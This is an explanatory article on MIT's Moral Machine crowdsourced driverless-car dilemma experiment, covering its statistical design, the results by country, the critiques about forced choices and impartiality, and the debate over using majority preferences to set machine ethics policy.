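# The Moral Machine experiment and the dispute over crowdsourced machine ethics

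## What the Moral Machine asked and what people answered

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable deadly crash. A team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched it in June 2016, and by the end of 2017 people in 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million choices on it. The team published its analysis in the journal *Nature* in 2018. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of the moral rules machines should follow, still use the results as a record of what the public wants. Others reject that use, arguing that the website gave people no way to ask for equal treatment, that a majority's preference does not make a rule right, or that a single crash is the wrong thing to ask about.

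The website's questions derive from the trolley problem, a thought experiment. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) traces it to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. In the familiar version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers vary the details to find out when, if ever, a person may cause one death to prevent several.

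With driverless cars, an engineer might have to settle the puzzle in advance. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) put versions of it to US residents in six online surveys. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People wanted others to own cars that minimize casualties but were reluctant to buy one themselves. When people in a later survey imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at all costs.

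Those surveys varied only a few things at a time, chiefly how many people would die and who was in the car. The same three researchers then planned the Moral Machine to cover far more. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Machine experiment* that a dozen preferences combine into millions of possible scenes, and that comparing countries requires even more respondents. No ordinary survey could recruit enough people, so the team built a game and hoped that players would share it.

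### One session on the website

In the site's main mode, a visitor worked through 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes had just failed. Two pictures showed what would happen if the car stayed on course or swerved, and each outcome killed one group and spared the other. Above the pictures was the question "What should the self-driving car do?" The visitor answered by clicking on one of the two outcomes, a forced choice with no third option.

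Each group had between one and five members, drawn from 20 characters that included children, elderly people, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested six dimensions, with two dilemmas for each:

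- **Species:** pets on one side, the same number of humans on the other.
- **Number:** the same characters on both sides, plus one to four extra on one of them.
- **Age:** each character faced an older one of the same sex, so that a boy might face a man or an elderly man.
- **Sex:** each female character faced her male counterpart.
- **Fitness:** larger people faced people of ordinary build or athletes, or people of ordinary build faced athletes.
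- **Status:** characters whom society ranks low faced characters whom it ranks higher. For the published result the team narrowed this to homeless people and executives.

The thirteenth dilemma was fully random and could set any group against any other.

Three more factors varied. Either group could be the one that died if the car did nothing, which gives two versions of each scene. The groups could be passengers against pedestrians, the reverse, or pedestrians against pedestrians, which gives three. The scene could have no crossing signal, a signal that made a group's crossing legal, or one that made it illegal, which also gives three. Together, these factors give 18 versions of each pairing of groups. The six dimensions allow 1,421,927 different pairings, so there are 25,594,686 possible scenes. Most of the pairings come from the number dimension, while age and fitness have only 461 each.

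In every scenario, the deaths were certain and the car recognized each character perfectly, including who was a doctor or a criminal. Awad and colleagues concede that both assumptions are technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. At the end of a session, visitors saw a summary comparing their choices with other users' and could share it. An optional survey asked about age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. It also included sliders for stating how much each factor in the dilemmas ought to matter, but the 2018 paper did not analyze the slider responses.

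### What the average effect measures

Nine factors vary at once, so a single choice does not show why a person made it. The team therefore used conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many features at random and estimates how much each one affects choices. Political scientists use it to study how voters respond to candidates who differ in age, education and income at the same time. In the Moral Machine, chance determines whether the younger group is in the car or on the road, and whether it will die if the car stays on course. These circumstances even out over millions of dilemmas, so a remaining difference in how often people spare the younger and the older group reflects age.

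The method's main measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), or average effect for short. It is the probability that users spare characters with one feature minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else. An average effect of 0 means the feature makes no systematic difference. The scale runs from −1 to 1 (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*).

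For age, the average effect was 0.49, which is the share of choices that spared the younger side minus the share that spared the older side. Every choice spared exactly one side, so the two shares add up to 1. Users therefore spared the younger side in roughly 74.5% of such choices and the older side in 25.5%. The figure does not mean that 49% of people favored the young. Awad and colleagues support this reading in the paper's supplement, where they describe 0.49 as the gap between the two groups' chances of being spared when a car must choose between them.

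The *Nature* paper shows most of the nine effects only as bars in a chart. Paulo and colleagues give numbers for all nine, and the last column below shows the result of the same arithmetic for each.

| Users favored | Over | Average effect | Approximate split of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 | 79% to 21% |
| More characters | Fewer characters | 0.51 | 75.5% to 24.5% |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% to 25.5% |
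| People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% to 32.5% |
| Higher status | Lower status | 0.35 | 67.5% to 32.5% |
| The fit | The large | 0.16 | 58% to 42% |
| Women | Men | 0.12 | 56% to 44% |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 | 55% to 45% |
| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 | 53% to 47% |

The team identified the top three preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, although a German ethics commission had already rejected distinctions by age in 2017. An average effect summarizes choices but does not measure how many people hold a preference or how firmly they hold it.

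The effect sizes also depend on which pairings the website offered. In the data behind the table, the young always faced the old and women always faced men. Late in the project the team added a small share of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, and kept them out of the main results. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects for species, age, sex, fitness and status, because a user choosing between two groups of men cannot express a preference about sex. The effect for number would stay at 0.51 and the three effects for the layout of the scene would grow. Each preference would keep its direction, but sparing more lives would rank first, well ahead of sparing humans over pets at about 0.29.

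The team used the fully random dilemmas for a second analysis, which took scenes with one character alone on a side and measured how much more or less likely that character was to be spared than an ordinary adult man or woman would have been. The baby in a stroller ranked first, followed by the girl, the boy, the pregnant woman, the two doctors, the female athlete, the female executive, the male athlete and the male executive. Next were the large woman, the large man, the homeless person, the old man and the old woman. The criminal ranked below every other human and was spared less often than the dog. The cat ranked last. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's, and a cat's was 0.16 lower. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.49 for age, because they measure the effect of swapping one character for another while a random group of up to five stands on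 the other side.

### How countries differed

The website estimated each visitor's location from their IP address. The team computed the nine average effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale, and used hierarchical clustering to group countries with similar profiles. This method starts with each country as its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until all of them are joined in a single tree. The tree's three largest branches became the three clusters in the paper.

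The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other Far Eastern countries, as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Much of the Southern cluster is Latin American, but it also includes France and territories with a history of French influence. Countries in the Eastern cluster showed a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Countries in the Southern cluster showed stronger preferences than the others for sparing the young, women, the fit and people of higher status. Their preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers varied little among the three clusters, as did the preference for sparing people who crossed legally.

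To test whether the groupings were meaningful, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine groups and compared these with nine cultural regions from an established map of world values. About 59% of countries were in a group where their own region was the most common, far more than in 1,000 random groupings. The match was still loose. Brazil was grouped with Poland, Russia and Ukraine, and France with Hungary, Morocco and Mongolia.

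Most of this variation is in the strength of a preference rather than its direction. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists country scores from the project's results website, which set the weakest preference among 117 countries to 0 and the strongest to 1. On sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. A score of 0 here still represents a preference for saving the larger group. In the country charts that Awad and colleagues published, the average effect runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so even at the bottom of the range users chose the larger group in about 70% of cases.

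The team then compared the effects with national statistics using Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation in which 0 means no association and 1 means that two rankings of countries match exactly. Users in countries that score high on individualism, a measure of how far a culture puts the person before the group, had a stronger preference for sparing more lives (ρ = 0.50) and for sparing the young (0.43). Users in countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally (0.30). In countries with more income inequality, users had a stronger preference for sparing executives over homeless people (0.41). The preference for sparing women over men was stronger in countries where women's health and survival are better relative to men's (0.29).

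None of these figures establishes a cause. Individualism, wealth and the rule of law tend to occur together. Awad and colleagues control for some of this overlap in their regressions, but they say they do not try to identify the reasons for the correlations. A correlation between countries also doesn't show which people within a country hold a view. The users who favored executives in an unequal country may not be the ones who live with inequality every day. The pattern may also partly reflect who visited the site. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility for income inequality, since richer people may be over-represented among users in the most unequal countries.

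### Who took part

The analysis covers 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million self-selected users between June 2016 and December 2017. Of those who finished a session, 492,921 filled in the demographic survey. About 70% of these respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

The team split the survey-takers by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and the two halves of a split never leaned in opposite directions on any of the nine preferences. For example, both men and women spared women more often, though the preference was stronger among women. Kim and colleagues also compared Eastern and Western countries and again found that no human subgroup reversed a preference. This matters for the sampling problem because, if men and women lean the same way, a surplus of men changes the size of an effect but not its direction.

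The team also tested the US sample by sorting survey-takers into cells by age, sex, income and education, and giving each cell its weight in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The five strongest effects barely changed and kept their order. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. The check is useful but narrow, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that people who played the game think like people in the same demographic group who didn't, and the team did not repeat it for the other 129 countries.

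The team also checked whether the design of the game affected the results. The effects were similar regardless of which dilemma came first, which side of the screen an outcome appeared on, and whether people used a phone or a desktop computer. They were also similar when the team kept only each user's first full session. But people who opened the written description of a scene showed larger effects, probably because the small icons were hard to tell apart, so the published numbers may understate some preferences.

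A worldwide average is also a problem because it gives most weight to the countries that sent the most visitors, among them the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Awad and colleagues considered weighting countries equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India, or by population, but found that either option could be criticized. The choice of weighting still affects later research. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) used the 2018 average as the human standard for scoring 75 configurations of language models, but cautioned that the data come mostly from people in Western countries.

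The authors defend the sample as close to the internet-connected, technically minded public that is likely to adopt driverless cars first. They also argue that the data are reliable because they match known cultural differences. That match is good evidence that people were not clicking at random. It is weaker evidence that the average effect in any one country equals what a representative survey there would find, since a skewed sample can preserve the differences between countries and still misstate the average in each. The authors warn policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what societies prefer. They also note that no dilemma involved a user's relatives or spouse. Every answer was a stated preference about an imagined crash in which the user had nothing to lose.

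## Do forced choices show that people want unequal treatment?

The Moral Machine made users choose which of two groups to spare. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this design could hardly have revealed a wish for equal treatment. Asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that the car will treat them differently. People who want the car to ignore sex cannot say so, but they still have to choose, and their choice is averaged in as a preference for one sex.

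Of the nine effects, Bigman and Gray dispute only those of personal features, such as age, sex, fitness and status. They accept the effects of structural features, such as how many people stand on each side and whether the car must swerve to spare them, because earlier research had already found that people prefer to save more lives and to cause harm by inaction rather than action. If the public wanted cars to kill men, the old and the poor first, it would be rejecting a principle of equal treatment found in the US Constitution, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German ethics code for driverless cars.

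### Three studies with a way out

In April 2019 Bigman and Gray surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom on this question. Both samples roughly matched the national population in age, gender and ethnicity, though older people were somewhat under-represented. Participants answered eight questions, one for each of the Moral Machine's dimensions except species, and were randomly assigned to one of two versions. In the first, 1,129 people had to choose, for example, between killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. In the second, the other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

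In the forced version, 87.7% of participants chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of those who could choose to treat the sexes equally did so. Because participants were assigned to the versions at random, the two groups should have held much the same views. This suggests that at least 85% of people would choose women if forced to, but would choose equal treatment if it were offered. When it was offered, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question, including the one about age (77.3%), except whether to save more people or fewer.

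The 87.7% is also far higher than the Moral Machine's figure, since users there spared women in only about 56% of the choices that tested sex. Bigman and Gray describe their forced-choice results as closely matching the Moral Machine's, but for sex the results match in direction and not in size. This is probably because users of the website also had to weigh everything else in the scene, such as the crossing signal and the car's course. When a question is about sex alone, even a slight preference is enough to decide the answer.

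In the first study, equal treatment was the only answer that did not mention killing, which may have made it more appealing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it for a second study, with 843 Americans from an online panel. The car would now decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose this option for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

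In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two driverless cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on structural features, and the other also considered age, gender, status and other personal features. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. This choice is close to the one a regulator would face, but it bundles all the personal features together. Someone who would favor children but is appalled by a car that favors executives has to reject the second car, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about age alone.

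### The Moral Machine team's reply

*Nature* published the Moral Machine team's response, *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), alongside the critique. The team agrees that the way researchers measure preferences can affect what they find. It defends forced choice as a way to learn how much weight people give each priority when it conflicts with others, which separate questions about single features cannot show. It also concedes that the experiment gave users no way to state outright that age should not count.

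Users who wanted the car to ignore age could act on that view, however. The two outcomes in every scene differed in at least two respects, so these users could decide by something else, for instance by always keeping the car on course. The team points out that if millions of users had done so, age would have had the smallest of the nine effects. It had the third largest, which shows that many users let age influence their choices. This doesn't show that they wanted a car to do the same, because a person who would prefer an age-blind car may still spare the child when the game makes them choose who dies.

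The team's next point concerns wording. In Bigman and Gray's first study, two of the answers spelled out who would be killed, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. An equally accurate version of the third, the team suggests, would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The rewritten option in the second study falls somewhere between the two phrasings, and for half of the questions the share choosing equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points. (The printed reply garbles this as a decrease "by 16 percentage points to 27%"; the accepted manuscript has the correct range.)

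Support for equal treatment fell from 77.3% to 61.1% on age, but by only about five points on gender. The wording probably accounts for part of the change, but the participants also changed, from samples matched to two national populations to a convenience sample of Americans on a different platform. Even after the drop, a majority favored equal treatment on age, and very large majorities favored it on gender, fitness and status.

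The team also used data it had left out of the 2018 paper, from the website's optional sliders, one for each of the nine dimensions. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users could drag it to show how much age should matter and in which direction. The midpoint meant treating both alike. The team analyzed the final positions for 585,531 users who had moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

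On species, number, age and lawfulness, the slider answers clearly favored the same side as the choices in the game, and equal treatment was not the most common answer. On fitness, sex, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, where the game had found only weak effects, the most common answer was the midpoint. The answers clearly conflicted with the choices only on social status, where users had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often asked for equal treatment on the slider. The team interprets this as an implicit bias that users would probably be unhappy to see a car act on.

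The sliders are weaker evidence than they appear, because the website set each one's starting position using a rough estimate of the user's own preference, computed from the choices that user had just made. Someone who had twice spared the younger side found the age slider already set toward the baby. People tend to stay near a starting value, and they may also like to appear consistent. The team tried to correct for this by repeating the analysis with only those users who had moved the slider in question. But those users had also started from the suggested position, and only about a third of users (190,862 of 585,531) moved the slider that people touched least.

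The midpoint also had no label. A user could take it to mean that the car should treat both groups alike, that the user was undecided, or that the topic was unimportant. Bigman and Gray's third option was less ambiguous, though it had the loaded wording that the team criticizes. Starting the slider near a user's earlier choices makes a wish for equality harder to detect, while leaving the midpoint unlabeled can make indecision or indifference look like such a wish. The starting positions make the age result less secure, because users' earlier choices had mostly favored the young. Those choices had also leaned toward high-status characters, so the starting positions support the status result, although some of the users who ended at the midpoint may have been undecided.

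### What a car that treats people equally would do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they take this to mean that certain facts, such as a victim's sex, must not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for hitting one person rather than another, but it doesn't determine whom the car should hit, so engineers also need a decision rule. The car might stay on course, draw lots, or alternate from one crash to the next.

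Who dies can depend on which of these rules the car follows. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, staying on course always kills the woman. That is impartial, because her sex plays no part, but it does not give the two an equal chance of surviving. Now suppose a mother and child are both in the path. Swerving left would kill only the child, swerving right would kill only the mother, and staying on course would kill both. A sensible rule would have to exclude staying on course, because the second death is needless, and then draw lots between the swerves.

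To see whether the rule matters to people, the three researchers gave 102 participants dilemmas about age, gender and status in November 2023. Each dilemma came in three versions, in which the third, impartial answer was to stay on course, choose at random or alternate. Participants chose the impartial answer 68.1% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76.1%), followed by random choice (67.0%) and alternation (61.1%). The type of dilemma made a larger difference. Participants chose the impartial answer in 89.5% of dilemmas about gender and 73.5% of those about a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41.2% of those about a child and an elderly person. In the other 58.8%, they saved the child.

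The table sets these results beside Bigman and Gray's second study and the Moral Machine's sliders.

| Feature | Chose equal treatment, reworded option (843 people) | Most common slider answer (585,531 people) | Chose an impartial rule (102 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | Equal treatment | 89.5% |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Equal treatment | Not tested |
| Status | 84.7% | Equal treatment | 73.5% |
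| Age | 61.1% | Favor the young | 41.2% |
| Lawfulness | At most 46.9% | Favor the lawful | Not tested |

Both camps' data show that most people choose equal treatment on gender, fitness and status when they have that option. The main dispute is about age. One of the critics co-wrote the study in which a majority favored the young, so the finding does not come from the Moral Machine's defenders. The researchers suspect that the format explains the difference from Bigman and Gray's result, since their own participants chose among concrete rules while Bigman and Gray's could endorse equality without saying what the car would do. The study had only 102 participants, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The three researchers also raise a possibility for future work, that lawfulness may differ from the other features because a person who crosses against the signal is partly responsible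 for the danger.

Even the preference for saving more lives, which both sides treat as settled, is less uniform than forced choices suggest. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) asked 389 Americans whether a car that must kill either one pedestrian or two should spare the one, spare the two, or decide by drawing lots. Of these, 67.6% chose to save the two, but 30.6% preferred the draw. The researchers also ran a version with real stakes in a German laboratory, where participants could cancel one person's earnings, cancel two people's, or let a computer choose at random. Of the 50 people whose decision took effect, 48% canceled one person's earnings and 46% left the choice to the computer. In a hypothetical version with 52 people, the shares were 55.8% and 34.6%.

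*Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) goes further, reporting robust support across three experiments for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival, even when one life is set against many. This is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's finding that people favored equal treatment on every question except the number of lives at stake. A lottery with stated odds may appeal to people for reasons that don't apply to a general promise of equal treatment. Many researchers treat the two as the same. For example, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of how an AI teammate affects group discussion of a driverless-car dilemma, offers participants a "treat equally" answer and equates it with randomization.

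### Why an average cannot settle the matter

The Moral Machine's figures cannot show how many people wanted equal treatment, because very different mixes of preferences would produce the same average effect. For age the effect was 0.49, which means that the younger side survived in 74.5% of choices. That would happen if 49% of people always spared the young and 51% ignored age, sparing each side half the time (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745). It would also happen if nobody ignored age, either because everyone spared the young about three times in four or because 74.5% always spared the young and the rest always spared the old.

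Repeated answers from the same person would help to tell them apart. Each session of the game contained two dilemmas about age. If a person's two answers were independent of each other, the three publics would leave different traces:

| Public | Young both times | One of each | Old both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% always spare the young, 51% ignore age | 61.75% | 25.5% | 12.75% |
| Everyone spares the young 74.5% of the time | 55.5% | 38% | 6.5% |
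| 74.5% always spare the young, 25.5% always the old | 74.5% | 0% | 25.5% |

The average effect does not include this information. Counting repeated answers would still not identify people who always spare the young when forced to choose but would choose equal treatment if the website offered it. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment for women and men when they had that option.

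Political scientists have had a similar argument about elections. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the average effect cannot by itself establish what a majority prefers, and can point the opposite way even when every respondent is rational. This is because it combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly that preference drives their choices. For example, if 60% of users slightly preferred to spare women and did so in 55% of dilemmas, while the other 40% always spared men, women would survive in only 33% of choices (0.6 × 0.55). The average effect would be 0.34 in favor of men, although most users lean toward women.

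*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* defends the average effect as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences. The average effect is the change in a candidate's expected vote share when one attribute changes, however varied or strong voters' preferences are. The two positions are compatible. A campaign manager who wants to know about vote share can use the average effect. The Moral Machine's equivalent of vote share is the share of imagined crashes in which the young survive. But a regulator who wants to know whether most people would accept a rule that favors the young needs a count of people, which the average effect doesn't provide.

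Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) objected to any use of the results in policy well before Bigman and Gray's critique appeared. Their letter to *Nature* was titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

All of these surveys, including the critics', assume that people already have preferences to measure. The Moral Machine team raises some doubt about this in its reply. It suggests that the two methods may be measuring one stable set of preferences, or that each may be drawing out a different part of views that are fragmented and not yet settled.

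One way to check is to ask people the same question again later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked participants three times, six to eight days apart, to judge the same dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 8% and 20% of those participants switched sides on whether the sacrifice should go ahead. Boerstler and colleagues also tested a format closer to the Moral Machine's. Their participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs of patients appeared repeatedly in a different layout.

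When almost everyone agreed on a pair of patients, people repeated their answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their usual answer roughly 10% to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger of two studies never changed an answer. People took longer over the answers that broke their own pattern, which suggests that they weren't being careless. They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

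Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that answers to the same case changed 6% to 20% of the time. Statistical models of the same person's choices also grew less alike as the days passed. Some participants seemed to simplify their decisions by relying more on the feature they cared about most, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell from a choice alone whether a person has changed their mind after reflection or is merely tired.

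These findings weaken the Moral Machine's averages less than one might expect. If people sometimes click against their own view at random, the errors shrink an effect toward zero but cannot create one. In the kidney data, one average near the middle concealed two opposed groups. Participants as a whole split 52.9% to 47.1% on a controversial pair, but a typical person gave their more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. That figure would have been only about 60% if each person had been choosing almost at random, so most of the disagreement was between people with fairly steady views. Crash dilemmas may differ, and neither kidney study let participants decline to rank the patients.

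Changing the form of a question can change people's answers more than the passage of time does. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people in all, comparing killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two side by side. Landy and colleagues conclude that people construct at least some moral judgments on the spot, in response to the task.

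A Moral Machine scene and a question about how to program all cars are different tasks in this way, so a gap between the answers doesn't necessarily mean that one shows people's true preference and the other distorts it. For gender and status, respondents have favored equal treatment under several phrasings of the question. For age, the share favoring equal treatment has ranged from 41.2% to 77.3%, depending on the wording and the sample, so a regulator who wanted to follow public opinion on age would first have to decide which question to ask.

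## Should majority preferences decide how a machine acts?

Even if researchers knew what the public wants, a regulator would still need a reason to follow it. The Moral Machine team gives a practical reason, which is that driverless cars can save lives only if people buy them and tolerate them on the road, and people will do neither if the cars follow rules that offend them. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to know what the public thinks. In the *Nature* paper, Awad and colleagues say that even if ethicists agreed on how to solve crash dilemmas, their work would be "useless" if citizens disagreed and opted out.

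People may refuse to buy cars that follow rules they dislike. This is a good argument for consulting the public, but it does not show that a regulator should follow the majority's preferences. A regulator who expects a rule to be unpopular can explain it, or pay people to buy the cars anyway. The argument also applies equally to wise and prejudiced views, because either can keep people from buying a car.

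The claim that offensive rules drive people away also needs more evidence than the Moral Machine provides. The best support comes from the team's 2016 surveys, in which people were reluctant to buy cars that minimize casualties. So the rules do affect demand, but most people thought the rule that put buyers off was right. Moral Machine users chose what the car should do and were never asked what they would buy, so a regulator who relied on their answers to predict sales could be badly wrong.

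The team's forecasts of public anger go beyond its data. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a rule giving jaywalkers less protection might be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. However, users in all five countries favored people who crossed legally and differed only in how strongly. The *Nature* paper predicts a strong backlash on the day a driverless car sacrifices children. That may be right, but the experiment did not measure how people react to a real crash.

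### What the team wants regulators to do with the answers

The team has said several times that it does not want majorities to make the rules. According to the *Nature* paper, public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and regulators need not let cars favor children just because the public does. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* says that policy experts should decide ethical trade-offs, not a referendum. The experts might use public preferences to settle disagreements among themselves, or to see when they will have to defend an unpopular decision. A footnote adds that respondents' answers are not sufficient on their own to inform the programming of cars.

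The team makes similar points in Behavioral Scientist articles for general readers. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* describes the role of crowdsourcing as "modest yet valuable", and *Your (Future) Car’s Moral Compass* warns that people's stated preferences do not necessarily make for wise or just policy.

The last page of the *Nature* paper is harder to reconcile with this. There the team calls machine ethics a chance to decide "as a community" what is right and wrong, and to make sure machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". On a generous reading, the community would debate the matter first and the survey only starts that debate, which is how the paper describes the website's purpose. But a reader could easily take "these moral preferences" to mean the ones in the paper's charts. Three members of the team also helped build a system that chooses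 victims by combining users' answers.

The team has explicitly rejected the view that whatever is popular is right, though some critics accuse it of holding that view. Their stronger objection is that the team never says what should overrule a popular preference, or when.

### Harris's objections

The bioethicist John Harris published one of the harshest critiques, *The Immoral Machine*, in 2020. He calls the experiment "useless" and says that using sampled preferences to decide who lives and who dies is "outrageous in the extreme".

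One of his objections is that a preference is not a moral judgment. People who make a moral judgment can be asked for their reasons, and may have to give up the judgment if the reasons are bad. Participants in the Moral Machine clicked on their choices and were not asked for reasons. The distinction matters for results like the preference for high-status characters, which the team itself interprets as an implicit bias.

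Harris also points out that the law rarely accepts necessity as an excuse for killing. The classic English case is *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they argued that they would otherwise have starved. Public approval of a preference does not give a manufacturer permission to build a car that acts on it. This is a serious problem for a company or an owner who wants to choose the car's victims, but less of one for a legislature, which can change the law and has to decide what a car may do when someone will die whichever way it goes.

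His third objection concerns the website's questions, which covered age, sex, fitness and status, but not race. If they had covered race, and users had spared white characters more often than Black ones, nobody on the team would have proposed that preference as a building block for machine ethics, however large the effect. Some preferences, then, should have no influence on policy even if most people hold them, and whoever chose the questions had already made a moral judgment about which preferences to collect. Bigman and Gray make the same point about race.

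The example is plausible. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, cite smaller studies of trolley dilemmas in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. The Moral Machine team could reply that it never promised to adopt every preference it measured. But it would then need a reason for excluding race that does not also exclude sex or status, and the size of an effect is not such a reason.

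### From 1.3 million users to one rule

The three team members helped to build the system that most directly attempts to let the public decide. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue that machines can make ethical decisions by combining people's opinions, even though nobody agrees on the correct principles. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine users.

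The system describes each outcome of a crash with 23 features, including the number of victims of each of the 20 character types, the total number of victims, and whether they are passengers or pedestrians. It then estimates how much weight each user gives to each feature. To calculate the probability that a user chooses one outcome over another, the system multiplies each difference between their features by the user's weight for that feature and adds up the results. It then converts the total to a probability with the cumulative normal distribution, Φ. The formula is Φ(β · (x − z)), where β is the user's list of weights, x is the feature list of the chosen outcome, and z is the feature list of the other.

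A car could not consult 1.3 million models in the moment before a crash, so the researchers averaged the models' weights into a single list. The car would use this list to score each available outcome and choose the highest. In 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes each, the averaged list picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for dilemmas with ten outcomes.

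These figures show that little is lost in the averaging, but not that the models match the users, who had made only about 14 choices each. In a simulation with artificial voters whose true weights were known, 30 choices per voter produced the right collective winner only 84.3% of the time.

Noothigattu and colleagues would use the system only when every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not dictate an answer. They also ask whether gender and profession should count, but their list includes both.

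### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how this kind of averaging treats people who disagree with the majority. They imagine two groups, where everyone within a group has the same preferences. Each person's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and all the arrows are the same length. The smaller the angle between two arrows, the more often the two people agree.

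Feffer and colleagues also assume that the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. The two groups then disagree in a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The average arrow lies between the two. The share of disputed cases that are decided as the minority prefers is the angle between the average and majority arrows divided by the angle between the minority and majority arrows.

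Suppose two-thirds of people care only about how many die and one-third care only about the victims' ages. Their arrows are at right angles, with the majority's at (1, 0) and the minority's at (0, 1). The weighted average is (0.667, 0.333), which is 26.6 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority wins 26.6/90, or 29.5%, of the disputes, somewhat less than its third of the population. The car gives the number of deaths twice the weight of age, so the minority wins only when the difference in age is more than twice the difference in deaths, with both on the same scale.

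If the arrows are 170 degrees apart, the two groups want almost opposite things. The minority's arrow is (−0.985, 0.174) and the average is (0.338, 0.058), which is only 9.7 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority wins 9.7/170, or 5.7%, of the disputes. The same calculation for two more angles shows how the minority's share shrinks as the disagreement grows.

| Angle between the groups | Share of cases in dispute | Disputes won by a one-third minority |
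|---|---|---|
| 45° | 25% | 32.5% |
| 90° | 50% | 29.5% |
| 135° | 75% | 21.2% |
| 170° | 94.4% | 5.7% |

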